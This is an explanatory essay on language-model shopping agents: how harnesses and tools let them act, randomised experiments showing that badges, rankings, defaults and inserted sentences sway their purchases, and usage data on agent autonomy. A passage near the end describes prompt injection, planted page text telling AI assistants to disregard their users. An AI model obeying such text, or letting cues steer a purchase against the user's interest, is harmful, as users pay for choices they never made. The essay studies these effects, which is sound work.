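# Language-model agents that choose for their users, and what current evaluations miss about those choices

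## How a language model comes to act and choose for a user

A language model is a program that predicts what text is likely to follow a given passage. On its own, it can only produce text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can also act. Tools are functions the model can call to read or change something outside itself, and the harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and limits. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the term, found that researchers do not agree on a definition of "agent". OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as models that direct "their own processes and tool usage". In both descriptions, the user sets a goal and the system decides the steps, so it can make choices for the user.

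In the 1990s, before language-model agents existed, Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, argued that people would stop steering computers click by click and start delegating to "software agents". In *Intelligent Software*, Maes already expected some of them to have the authority to shop online. Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on an article Maes published in 1994, describes two obstacles: competence, or how an agent learns when to help, with what and how, and trust, or how a user can feel comfortable handing a task over. Maes favoured agents that learned from their own user. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* described one in 1995, a mail agent named Maxims that watched how its owner sorted messages and then suggested the next action in an extra column. Maes doubted that people would readily trust an agent "instructed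 by someone else". Language-model agents are largely of that kind, because a company trains them, mostly on other people's text, and they may start a task knowing almost nothing about the person they are shopping for. They are competent enough for companies to sell them, from Anthropic's Claude Cowork to the Universal Cart, a Google shopping hub that Owens and Law (2026) discuss in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. There has been less progress on trust. Interviewed decades later for Rogers's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Maes complained that agents are still easy to trick and that users put too much confidence in them.

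### From text to action

According to *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, "the model never runs anything on its own." The harness first gives the model a text description of the available tools and the format for requesting each one. When the model's output contains a request in that format (a tool call), ordinary code carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model produces the same sort of output to click a button as to write a sentence, and the click counts as an act only because a program executes the request.

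The tools set the outer limit of what an agent can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something. A model without tools can list products, but it needs an action tool to order one. The harness narrows this limit, for example by requiring the user to confirm every purchase. It also controls when the loop stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds a fourth part, the environment, which is the sites, files and systems the agent can reach, and argues that behaviour depends on all four together. So a finding that "model X prefers the first item" strictly applies only to model X with the harness, tools and kind of page that were tested.

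### One purchase, step by step

The loop is easy to follow in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which includes the text that one shopping agent received and wrote. The agent is instructed to add the best product from the open browser tabs to the shopping cart. Two tabs are open, each with a pair of headphones. The agent is also instructed to visit every tab and write down what it will need later, as if it would never see the page again.

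The first observation is the page for a Bluetooth headset with a USB adapter. The headset costs $38.99, has a 70% rating from two reviews, and is in stock. The model replies with its reasoning, a note for its memory, and exactly one action. The reasoning is roughly that there is a second product and a comparison needs both. The action is `tab_focus(0)`. The harness extracts that line from the reply, and the browser switches tabs.

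The second observation is the page for a pair of SuperEQ noise-cancelling headphones. The model's input now contains the code of this page, but the only information about the first headset is what the model wrote about it. The model's memory note lists the price, the rating, the features, the number of the "Add to Cart" button (1451), and a remark that the product cannot be returned. The model recorded this remark as another fact about the headset. The remark matches one of ten sentences that Cherep and colleagues insert into product pages to test whether they sway the choice.

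The printed trace stops there. If the model chooses the SuperEQ pair, it then writes a click on that page's cart button. If it chooses the headset, it writes a tab switch and then a click on element 1451. The harness ends the run once any product is in the cart, or after ten actions, though most runs take far fewer. The result is judged by the cart, not by the model's account of it. Anthropic makes the same distinction for flights, where an agent may write that it has booked one, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

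### What reaches the model

An agent may receive a shop's page in a quite different form from the one a person sees. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of common kinds of website for testing agents. Their software can provide any page as a screenshot, as HTML (the code from which a browser draws the page), or as an accessibility tree. The tree is a subset of the HTML that keeps the elements relevant to displaying the page and gives each one's role, text and properties. In the two text forms, every element can carry a number, so a model can click a button listed as "[1582] Add to Cart" by writing `click [1582]`. The software can also limit any of the three forms to the viewport, the part of the page visible without scrolling, because a model can process only a limited amount of text or an image of limited size.

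Each form leaves out some information. The agents in Cherep and colleagues' experiments received trimmed HTML for the visible part of the page and no images, so they compared headphones without seeing them. A model received content from further down the page only if it used an action to scroll, and most models tended to decide quickly instead. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave their agents a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, with no product pages to open.

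The same researchers also replaced the web page with a ranked list of structured data, which a shop could send to an agent through an interface meant for programs. A poster from the project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues' *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, reproduces part of such a list. Each toothpaste has eight fields: a number, a title, a price, a rating, a count of reviews, and three yes-or-no flags for "sponsored", "overall pick" and scarcity. One tube costs $35.97 and is sponsored, while another costs $12.96 and is flagged as an "overall pick". The list doesn't include photographs, review text or delivery dates.

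I doubt anyone who has designed such a list would call it neutral, even though it leaves out the colours and layout. Someone chose the eight fields, one product has to come first, and the platform's opinion of a toothpaste appears in the same format as its price.

Researchers write all this down compactly. An environment has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O and a transition rule T, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state:

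sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

At step t, the agent produces an action aₜ from the instruction, the current observation oₜ and a record of earlier observations and actions. The site then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a new observation. The state sₜ is everything true of the site at step t. *WebOperator* (2025), a method for searching through possible sequences of web actions, divides the state into a persistent part, such as data on the shop's server, and a temporary part, such as open tabs and scroll position. Putting headphones in the cart normally changes the persistent part, while scrolling changes only the temporary part. Zhou and colleagues treat the transition function T as deterministic, which suits a frozen copy of a website, whereas *WebOperator* allows for chance because live pages change by themselves. The agent receives only an observation of the state, and *VisualWebArena*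 (2024), a set of web tasks that involve images, describes this observation as partial.

Cherep and colleagues also add a function I that rewrites an observation before it reaches the agent, which then receives I(oₜ) instead of oₜ. The description of the headphones changes, but the headphones and the shop's database stay the same. If the agent now buys the other pair, either the new description or chance must explain the switch.

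### Open choices

An open choice is a decision for which the user's instruction leaves more than one acceptable option. If a user writes "order a stapler under $10" and the shop stocks four staplers at that price, any of the four fulfils the request. "Order the pink stapler" leaves no open choice if the shop has only one pink stapler. Allouah and colleagues built tasks of both sorts. In some, exactly one product qualified (the only pink stapler, the only fitness watch within a $25 budget), and an agent that picked anything else had failed. In their main experiments, they told the agent that the shopper had not "specified particular requirements" and asked it to judge what would suit a typical person, so nobody could write an answer key for those tasks.

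A request with one right answer can be worded much like one that requires the model to choose. A sample task in *WebArena* asks for the ergonomic chair "with the best rating". Unless there is a tie, that has one right answer, because the site stores the ratings. "Add the best product" looks similar, but the shop's database has no ranking of headphones from worst to best, so the model has to decide what "best" means before it can find the product.

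A request for a stapler may leave the choice open because the user does not care which one arrives, or because the user forgot to say that it must get through forty sheets. The instruction is the same in both cases, so the agent may need to ask. Anthropic considers knowing when to ask one of the harder unsolved problems in building agents, because research can fill some gaps in a plan and only the user can fill others, but an agent that stops at every gap gives up most of the autonomy that made it useful. Cherep and colleagues argue that a user who had to specify which site to use, how to filter the results and what to look for might as well do the shopping. More careful requests would leave less open, but they could not settle everything without removing the reason to delegate.

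A single request usually leaves the agent several choices. It chooses which shop to use, what to search for, which results to open and when to stop looking, and none of these choices appear on the receipt.

The model may choose one of the four staplers for its price or rating, which most buyers would accept as reasons. A badge or the stapler's place at the top of the page may have swayed it instead, and a single purchase can't show which of these decided the choice.

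### Randomised experiments and percentage points

Even a thousand observed purchases can't show what caused an agent's choices. Suppose agents buy staplers with an "Overall Pick" badge more often than staplers without one. The badge may have caused this, or the shop may give the badge to cheap, well-reviewed staplers that the agents would have bought anyway. A randomised experiment separates the two explanations by assigning the badge at random. Badged and unbadged staplers then don't differ systematically in anything else, so the badge caused any difference in how often agents buy them beyond what chance would produce.

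Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, including staplers. In every version they shuffled the products' positions, so a bad stapler was as likely as a good one to land in the top left corner. They also assigned the badges at random and multiplied each price by a random factor, with a spread that puts about two-thirds of the new prices between 74% and 135% of the original. Experiments like this can establish what influenced a choice in that shop and with those models, but showing that the buyer ended up with a worse stapler takes a separate argument about what the buyer wanted.

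Experiments on agents are easy to repeat because a researcher can restore exactly the same page, change a single sentence and run the agent again without it remembering the previous run. Cherep and colleagues tested each pair of products with no added sentence, with the sentence on the first product, and with the sentence on the second. With fifty pairs, ten sentences and three conditions, they had 1,500 set-ups. The same input can still lead to different purchases, because language models usually draw their output at random from the likely continuations. Researchers therefore report the share of many runs in which the agent chose each product.

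Researchers usually compare such shares in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If an agent picks a particular stapler in 25% of runs when it has no badge and in 40% when it has one, the badge has raised the stapler's share by 15 percentage points. It has also raised the stapler's sales by 60%, since 40 is 1.6 times 25, and a reader who confuses the two figures will badly misjudge the effect. The starting share also limits the possible gain, so an option that agents already choose 95% of the time can gain at most five points.

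Whether 15 points is a lot also depends on the number of runs. With 100 runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from luck alone) is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 points. A gap of 15 would stand out from that, while a gap of 5 could easily be noise. With 1,000 runs in each condition the figure drops to about 2 points. Small effects need a great many purchases, and Cherep and colleagues ran more than 80,000 trials across 17 models.

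## What people now hand over to agents

Cherep and colleagues ran their 80,000 trials in a test shop with no real customers. How much such results matter elsewhere depends on what people let agents do. Discussions of agent use often conflate three things that need separate evidence. Autonomy is how long an agent works without a person stepping in. The action space is the set of things its tools let it change. Discretion is how much the user's instruction leaves the agent to decide.

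An agent that renames one function across four thousand files may run for an hour with permission to change all of them, yet have almost nothing to decide. An agent that can only read web pages may take ten seconds to tell a family which of two hotels to book. Stein points out that autonomy depends on how a system is configured, while the action space depends on its tools, so the same model can have a lot of one and little of the other.

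A badge or a ranking can sway an agent's choice only if the user's instruction left a choice to make, so the experiments on steering concern tasks where the agent has discretion. Usage studies provide the least information about these tasks.

### How long agents work alone

Much of the evidence on autonomy comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, because the company can follow its sessions from beginning to end. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of each turn, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic infers that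 users' growing trust and ambition may have contributed along with the models' abilities. Turn length is a rough measure, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so looks less autonomous.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions; among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. That's plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

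Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Claude classified the calls, and when the researchers checked its work by hand, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but almost never missed it, so they treat their estimates as an upper bound. Involvement was lower for complicated goals (67% of calls), which probably require more decisions, than for minimal ones such as editing a line of code (87%).

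*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI employees and paid contractors, analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code. Weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Even so, fewer than 1% of people active on personal ChatGPT or Codex accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% on business accounts and nearly everyone at OpenAI.

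The same researchers had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task that users requested. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The sample was 0.1% of individual users, drawn from those who let OpenAI train on their data. The estimates measure the size of the task, not how long the agent ran or whether it succeeded. Someone who sends more requests is also more likely to send at least one that long, so some of the increase may come from heavier use.

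The median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours in an average day by running several agents at once. Outside the company, roughly two-thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time in the week studied. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and plenty of colleagues to learn from, so their usage is a poor guide to what an ordinary office does now.

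Companies that build agents for their own operations tend to give them less autonomy. In a survey published in December 2025, Pan and colleagues questioned 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use. According to Stein's summary, 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. Ten steps were still more than enough for the purchases in Cherep and colleagues' shop.

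### What the tools let agents change

To study what actions agents can take, Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Each server is a small program that offers one or more tools. A language model then labelled each tool as a perception, reasoning or action tool, and fourteen human checkers agreed with 81% of the labels.

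Measured by downloads, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein could match downloads to only 3,854 of the servers. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but the agent may never have called it. The method also credits each installation to every tool on the server, so a server installed for its one reading tool counts as nine-tenths action if it also has nine tools for writing files. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Action tools made up 36% of published tools, regardless of downloads.

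Even so, the trend is probably real. It came largely from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. A tool for sending cryptocurrency does only that, as its name shows, whereas a mouse click may close a pop-up or buy a sofa. As more agents work through clicks, a list of their tools reveals less about the decisions they make, which Stein acknowledges as a limit of the method.

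Anthropic's sample has the advantage of counting calls that agents actually made. Only 0.8% of them appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a percentage of calls can understate how often tasks include an irreversible action. If an agent makes 60 calls to compare flights and then one to buy a non-refundable ticket, only 1.6% of its calls are irreversible, but the task still ends in an irreversible purchase. Anthropic can't link its API customers' calls into sessions, so the data don't show what share of tasks end that way. Long coding jobs also pull the percentage down, because they add many small edits to the sample.

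### How much instructions leave open

None of these studies measured how often an instruction leaves more than one acceptable option. The closest measure is Anthropic's count of why Claude Code stops on its own, from a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches (35% of stops). Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify vague or incomplete requests, 12% to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval before acting.

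The 35% is a share of stops, not tasks, and it includes only the choices that the agent brought up. If Claude Code picks a database without mentioning it, that choice isn't counted. The figure therefore can't tell us how often open choices arise, but it does show that they are an everyday part of programming work. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic adds that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

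Johnston and colleagues found that the first message in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. People seem to hand over a broad job first and narrow it down afterwards. The agent therefore probably makes some of its most consequential choices, such as how to structure a program, when the user has told it the least about what they want.

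Some measures of autonomy don't separate how independently an agent works from how much discretion it has. Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of tool calls from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently. Routine checks on whether a computer system was healthy averaged 8.0, and trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7. The scores are close even though a monitoring routine can run unattended for weeks with almost nothing to choose, while trading involves constant choices.

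An instruction can also leave open something the user cares about a great deal, and so give the agent more discretion than the user intended. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, described a trial in which Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or failed to ask about them, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

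### Decisions about code, messages, money and health

Most of what agents decide today concerns software. It accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and for 67% of the tools and 90% of the server downloads in Stein's sample. Johnston and colleagues found that people use Codex to understand old code, configure systems and check changes, as well as to write new programs. This work involves many open choices, including which outside library to build on. Later sections describe experiments on those choices.

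Agents also handle messages, though on a smaller scale. No field outside software accounted for more than a few percent of calls. Anthropic's examples include agents that send meeting reminders, sort customer service requests, and watch an inbox to alert staff to urgent business. An agent that decides which emails are urgent also decides which ones can wait, so even work that may look clerical involves choosing for the user.

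Tools that let agents handle money have multiplied, but it is less clear how much people rely on them. Stein counted 47 public servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Anthropic found agents placing cryptocurrency trades, but could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 44% of the respondents who answered a question about fields of use named finance and banking, but much of the work in that field doesn't involve moving money.

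Agents in health mostly fetch and process information. Anthropic observed some that retrieved patients' medical records on request, and these had an average autonomy score of 3.2. Stein found tools for managing medication, but medical tools typically supported lesser tasks, such as processing an image, and could not authorise a prescription. Hospitals may have more powerful tools that they don't publish, so these findings are a lower bound on what medical agents can do.

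Agents already make restaurant reservations, which Anthropic gives as an example of small, well-defined jobs with autonomy scores of 3 to 4. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people used Perplexity's browser agent for shopping and travel as well as work and learning. Anthropic summarizes the same study as finding that productivity and learning dominated.

### Shopping up to December 2026

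Companies spent much of 2026 announcing agents that buy things. OpenAI had already tried Instant Checkout, a way to pay inside ChatGPT, but it worked with only a few merchants and struggled. In June, OpenAI joined Visa in a plan for agent payments, though the two companies did not yet know exactly what users would see, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Visa expected people to approve most purchases at first. In July, an engineer at the payments company MoonPay told Fortune (2026) that non-technical consumers could have their agents explore options and fetch prices but not buy anything. MoonPay had a reason to overstate this gap because it was launching a product to fill it.

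ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents it as a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. It opened to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, a paid plan, through OpenAI's personal assistant agents, called dots. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. The user registers a card and must then check the contents, price and card for every order and approve it with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar method. The payment network issues a substitute card number, which the agent passes to the shop, and the charge goes to the real card.

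The shop may still refuse the purchase, either because its fraud software mistakes a legitimate agent for a criminal's bot or because the company turns agents away on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, reported that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines had said it would block them from booking tickets. In November 2025 Amazon also sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. The dispute is largely about whether the customer's permission is enough when the shop objects. An agent that can't buy from Amazon will choose among the remaining shops, and the user may not realise that the largest one was missing.

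In surveys, many people are willing to take AI's shopping advice, but far fewer are willing to let it pay. Wahba's article reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend. The wording of the question probably makes a large difference. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) reports that one consumer in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without approval, which is a stronger commitment than trusting AI to "handle" them.

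Holiday sales data also suggest that agents make a tiny share of purchases. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites a *New York Times* report that Stripe, a large payment processor, recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe handled $40 billion in payments over the same days of 2025. If the 2026 total was similar, agents accounted for about 0.05% of the money. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, put their share at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. The two percentages needn't match, because the first is a share of money and the second is a share of orders. Stripe's head of economic research said the technology was three months old and that the people who used it seemed to be coming back.

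Advice from AI already affects far more spending than purchases by agents do. Wahba cites an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business. The estimate deserves some caution because it depends on the consultancy's guess about what customers would have bought anyway. Even a tenth of that would be $1.2 billion, compared with $20 million in agent orders over Stripe's holiday weekend, although the Stripe figure covers only a few days and a different company. For now, people who shop with the help of software usually still make the payment themselves.

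### Does approval keep the decision with the user?

If a person has to approve every purchase, the person is arguably still the one deciding, and the agent is an adviser whose picks the shopper can reject. Approval lets the shopper catch errors in price or quantity, such as a $90 stapler or an order for forty of them. With ChatGPT Wallet, it also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, which should help in a later dispute.

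But the user approves or refuses something that the agent has already selected. Suppose four staplers would all do, and a badge raises the chance that the agent proposes one of them from 25% to 40%. Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent proposes stapler i, and aᵢ the probability that the user approves it once proposed. Among completed purchases, the share of stapler i is

sᵢ = pᵢaᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ

where the sum runs over all four staplers. The formula holds whether a refusal ends the matter or sends the agent back for a fresh, independent try. If the user would approve any of the four equally readily, the approval rates cancel out and sᵢ = pᵢ. The badge's full 15 points then carry through to the checkout, even though a person approved every sale.

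Suppose a slightly fussier user approves the badged stapler 80% of the time and each of the others 90% of the time. The badged stapler's share of purchases would be about 23% without the badge and 37% with it, so the badge would still add about 14 points, down from 15. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is general. Approval undoes steering only if the user refuses the favoured option more often because the agent was steered towards it. To do that, the user needs to know something about the alternatives. The items, the total and the card are enough to spot a mistake, but they don't include the three staplers that the agent passed over. A determined user could ask to see them, but this would take up some of the time that delegating was supposed to save.

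People may also approve less carefully as they get used to an agent. The rise in automatic approval among Claude Code's users is consistent with this, but they also interrupt the agent more often, which counts against it. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test, compare and review the results before releasing them. A programmer may discover a bad choice when a test fails, but a shopper whose agent bought an adequate stapler has no similar way to find out that a better one was available.

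Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely to agents, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Such limits restrict what an agent can do, but they do much less to restrict its discretion among the options that remain. An agent with $50 a month for stationery can still choose any stapler that fits the budget.

Users make more of the decision when Claude Code offers them a choice of approaches than when it asks for approval. When it stopped on its own initiative, it asked the user to choose about three times as often as it asked for permission, not counting the permission prompts built into the product. But the agent lists and describes the approaches, so something that swayed it earlier may already have removed an option or made another sound better. An experienced programmer can often think of the missing approach and type it in,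 while someone buying a stapler is less likely to know what was left off the list.

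## Choice architecture, and how it differs from information, deception and attack

Someone at an online shop decides which stapler to list first, which ones get a badge and which delivery option to tick in advance. These decisions are examples of choice architecture, the way a page orders, labels, preselects and describes options for whoever must choose. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2012) illustrates the idea with an imaginary school cafeteria, where children take food from the beginning or end of the line more often than from the middle. The director could arrange the food to improve the children's diets, to raise profits, or at random. She could also try to give the children what they would choose "on their own", but their choices depend on the arrangement, and the food has to be arranged in some way. The same difficulty arises when a user asks an agent for "the best" headphones,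 because every list has an order and nobody can check what the agent would have picked without one.

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. Sunstein (2014), in *Nudging*, gives examples that include default rules, reminders, warnings, statements about what most people do, and disclosure of facts such as the full cost of a credit card. Because some nudges work by informing people, an experiment can show that a label nudged an agent without showing that the label deceived it.

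### Why people are susceptible, and why machines might not be

The usual explanation for why nudges work goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the options, has stable preferences, and can calculate which option satisfies them best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity, and suggested that they often look for an outcome that is good enough. This idea has been called bounded rationality since 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

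Bounded rationality is enough to make the order of options affect a choice. Let u(a) be the value of option a. Economic man picks the option with the highest u(a), so shuffling the list can't change his pick unless there is a tie. A person who settles for "good enough" sets a level k and takes the first option for which u(a) ≥ k. One of Simon's examples is a homeowner who considers $15,000 an acceptable price and has to accept or reject each offer before the next one comes. If offers of $16,000 and $25,000 arrive in that order, the house sells for $16,000, but it sells for $25,000 if the order is reversed, even though the homeowner has no preference for early offers.

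Thaler and Sunstein call idealised choosers Econs and real ones Humans. A menu's layout wouldn't matter to Econs, but Humans often keep a default out of laziness, fear or distraction. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which layout also affected language models' choices. One might expect otherwise, as the paper describes, because none of those causes seems to apply to a model that can read eight toothpaste listings in seconds.

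One weakness in the expectation is that Econs can compute without limit and have a complete set of preferences, while a language model has at most the first of these advantages. An agent with an open choice may compute quickly, but it doesn't know how the user would rank the remaining staplers, and computing faster wouldn't give it that ranking. Its computation is also limited, which is why the shopping agents described earlier had to rely on their own notes.

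The other reason for doubt is that models are trained on human text. People who mention that a product is an expert's top pick probably tend to recommend it, and a model can learn that association without being tired or rushed. Later training on human judgements may strengthen it. Halimeh and colleagues point to research on sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human feedback to agree with a user's stated views. Cherep and colleagues also suspect training data and reward signals, but neither group varied the training, so this explanation is still a conjecture, and it doesn't predict how strong the effect should be. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) warns that training on human data doesn't guarantee human-like choices, and the agents it tested responded to nudges more strongly than people did.

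### Where the boundaries lie

**Cue and relevant information.** A product feature is relevant information in its own right if swapping it between two products changes what the buyer gets or pays, and a cue if it doesn't. Price is relevant information because the buyer pays a different amount if two staplers swap prices, while a badge is a cue because the buyer still gets the same stapler for the same money. Some of the ten sentences that Cherep and colleagues inserted into product pages aren't cues by this test. They count "This product cannot be returned" as a nudge, but a buyer who can't return a headset gets a worse deal, so an agent has good reason to avoid it. Ratings are cues, because headphones sound the same whatever their rating. A rating can matter only as evidence about the headphones, and the test doesn't show how good that evidence is.

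**Nudge and price incentive.** The test is whether the change alters what the buyer pays or receives. Moving a $9 stapler to the top of the page does not, but a $3 coupon does. Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, excludes taxes, subsidies and fines on this ground. The definition of a nudge rules out only significant changes, so the boundary depends on the size of the change relative to the item's price. Free shipping worth $5 is a large incentive on a $9 stapler and a trivial one on a $900 sofa.

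**Nudge and dark pattern.** *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes dark patterns as manipulative designs that mislead users into choices at odds with their interests and intentions. The test is whether the result matches what the user set out to do. A shop nudges its customers when it lists its own brand first, but it uses a dark pattern when its "Continue" button also adds a $6 protection plan.

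The two categories overlap. Sunstein wrote in 2014 that nudges should never take the form of trickery, but that is advice to designers and isn't part of the 2008 definition. A pre-ticked box for the protection plan changes behaviour predictably, forbids nothing and takes one click to undo, so it can meet both definitions. Thaler and Sunstein later adopted the word "sludge" for bad nudges. UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that lets people subscribe with one click but makes them phone to cancel. Subscribers may understand this and still put off the call. When an agent does the shopping, the relevant intention is the user's. An agent may knowingly accept the protection plan, but the user has still bought something they never asked for.

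Prompt injection is text planted in what an agent reads that poses as an instruction to it. It differs from choice architecture, information and deception in that it wouldn't make sense to a human customer as a description of the goods or the offer. "Best seller" would make sense to a customer, but a passage telling AI assistants to disregard their users wouldn't. A command can still be ordinary sales talk, like the "Buy now!" that ends one of the sentences in Cherep and colleagues' experiment. Halimeh and colleagues draw the same boundary, describing prompt injection as a hostile intrusion and nudges as a routine part of websites that agents encounter in the normal course of a task. The two also need different defences, because an agent can in principle refuse all orders that come from a web page, but it can't shop without reading product descriptions. It might therefore resist every prompt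 injection and still buy whatever has a badge.

### Six hard cases

Suppose a user asks for a stapler under $10 and states no other preference. The source of a cue determines whether the agent serves this user by following it.

Cherep and colleagues added a line calling a product "Wirecutter's top pick", after the product-review site. If Wirecutter did pick a stapler, its reviewers compared several and liked that one best, which is a good reason to buy it. But the seller may have written the line, so it doesn't prove that Wirecutter made the pick. An agent with web access can look up the review, which may not be worth the trouble for a stapler but would be for a child's car seat. Another inserted line credits unnamed leading experts, and it deserves less weight because there is nothing to look up.

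An accurate "best seller" badge shows that many other people bought the stapler, which is a modest reason to expect it to work. But sales also depend on advertising, price and position on the page, and if agents buy best sellers because of the badge, their purchases help to keep it in place. A badge that the shop made up is what Guo and colleagues call fake social proof, one of their nine types of dark pattern.

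Whether a high rank is good evidence of a product's quality depends on how the shop ranks products. Sorting by customer satisfaction gives the agent some evidence, while selling the top spot mostly shows who paid. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, the researchers shuffled the products, so position was no evidence of quality. Even then, an agent that takes the first of four staplers does the user no harm if all four are equally good, since it has to break the tie somehow, but the user loses out if the third was better and the agent never compared it. If every agent picks the first product, sellers lower down the page lose sales in both cases.

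Thaler and Sunstein's distinction between helpful and self-serving defaults is useful for judging a preselected delivery option. This user would probably choose free standard delivery. If the shop has ticked $8 express delivery for a $9 stapler, the agent should untick it, because the user never asked for speed. Following a default makes more sense when whoever set it knew something useful. In one game that Cherep, Maes and Singh used, players chose among baskets of hidden prizes, and the default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. People and most of the models earned more when the game offered this default.

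"Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is an incentive because it changes what the buyer receives. Cherep and colleagues label it as an incentive but include it in their average effect for nudges. If two equally good staplers cost the same, it is sensible to take the one that comes with a free second stapler, so a strong response to the offer is not a sign of bias. But if the stapler with the offer costs $9 and one without it costs $7, taking the offer makes a user who has no use for a second stapler pay $2 more for no benefit.

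A "Sponsored" label discloses that a seller paid for the placement. It gives the agent a reason to ignore the product's position, but not much reason to accept or reject the product, since good products get advertised too. Refusing every sponsored product could leave the user with a worse one. The label doesn't always prevent deception. In *SusBench*, one test adds a button to a pizza site that reads "Start building your pizza" and carries the word "Sponsored". The button looks like the next step of the order, so an agent that clicks it has made a mistake despite the disclosure.

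### Bias or evidence?

Cherep and colleagues call agents "strongly biased choosers". They point out that agents respond to the same cues far more than people do, and that many models choose almost entirely by ratings even though ratings are a poor guide to quality.

They cite *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) as evidence of the weakness of ratings. It compared average user ratings with scores from Consumer Reports, which tests products, for 1,272 products in 120 categories, including bike helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors. According to a summary by CU Boulder (2016), de Langhe's university at the time, the product with the higher rating performed better in tests only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many averages came from too few ratings to be informative. Average ratings also failed to predict resale prices, and among products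 with the same test scores, they were higher for expensive products and premium brands. Shoppers still gave them a lot of weight, which the researchers attribute to an "illusion of validity".

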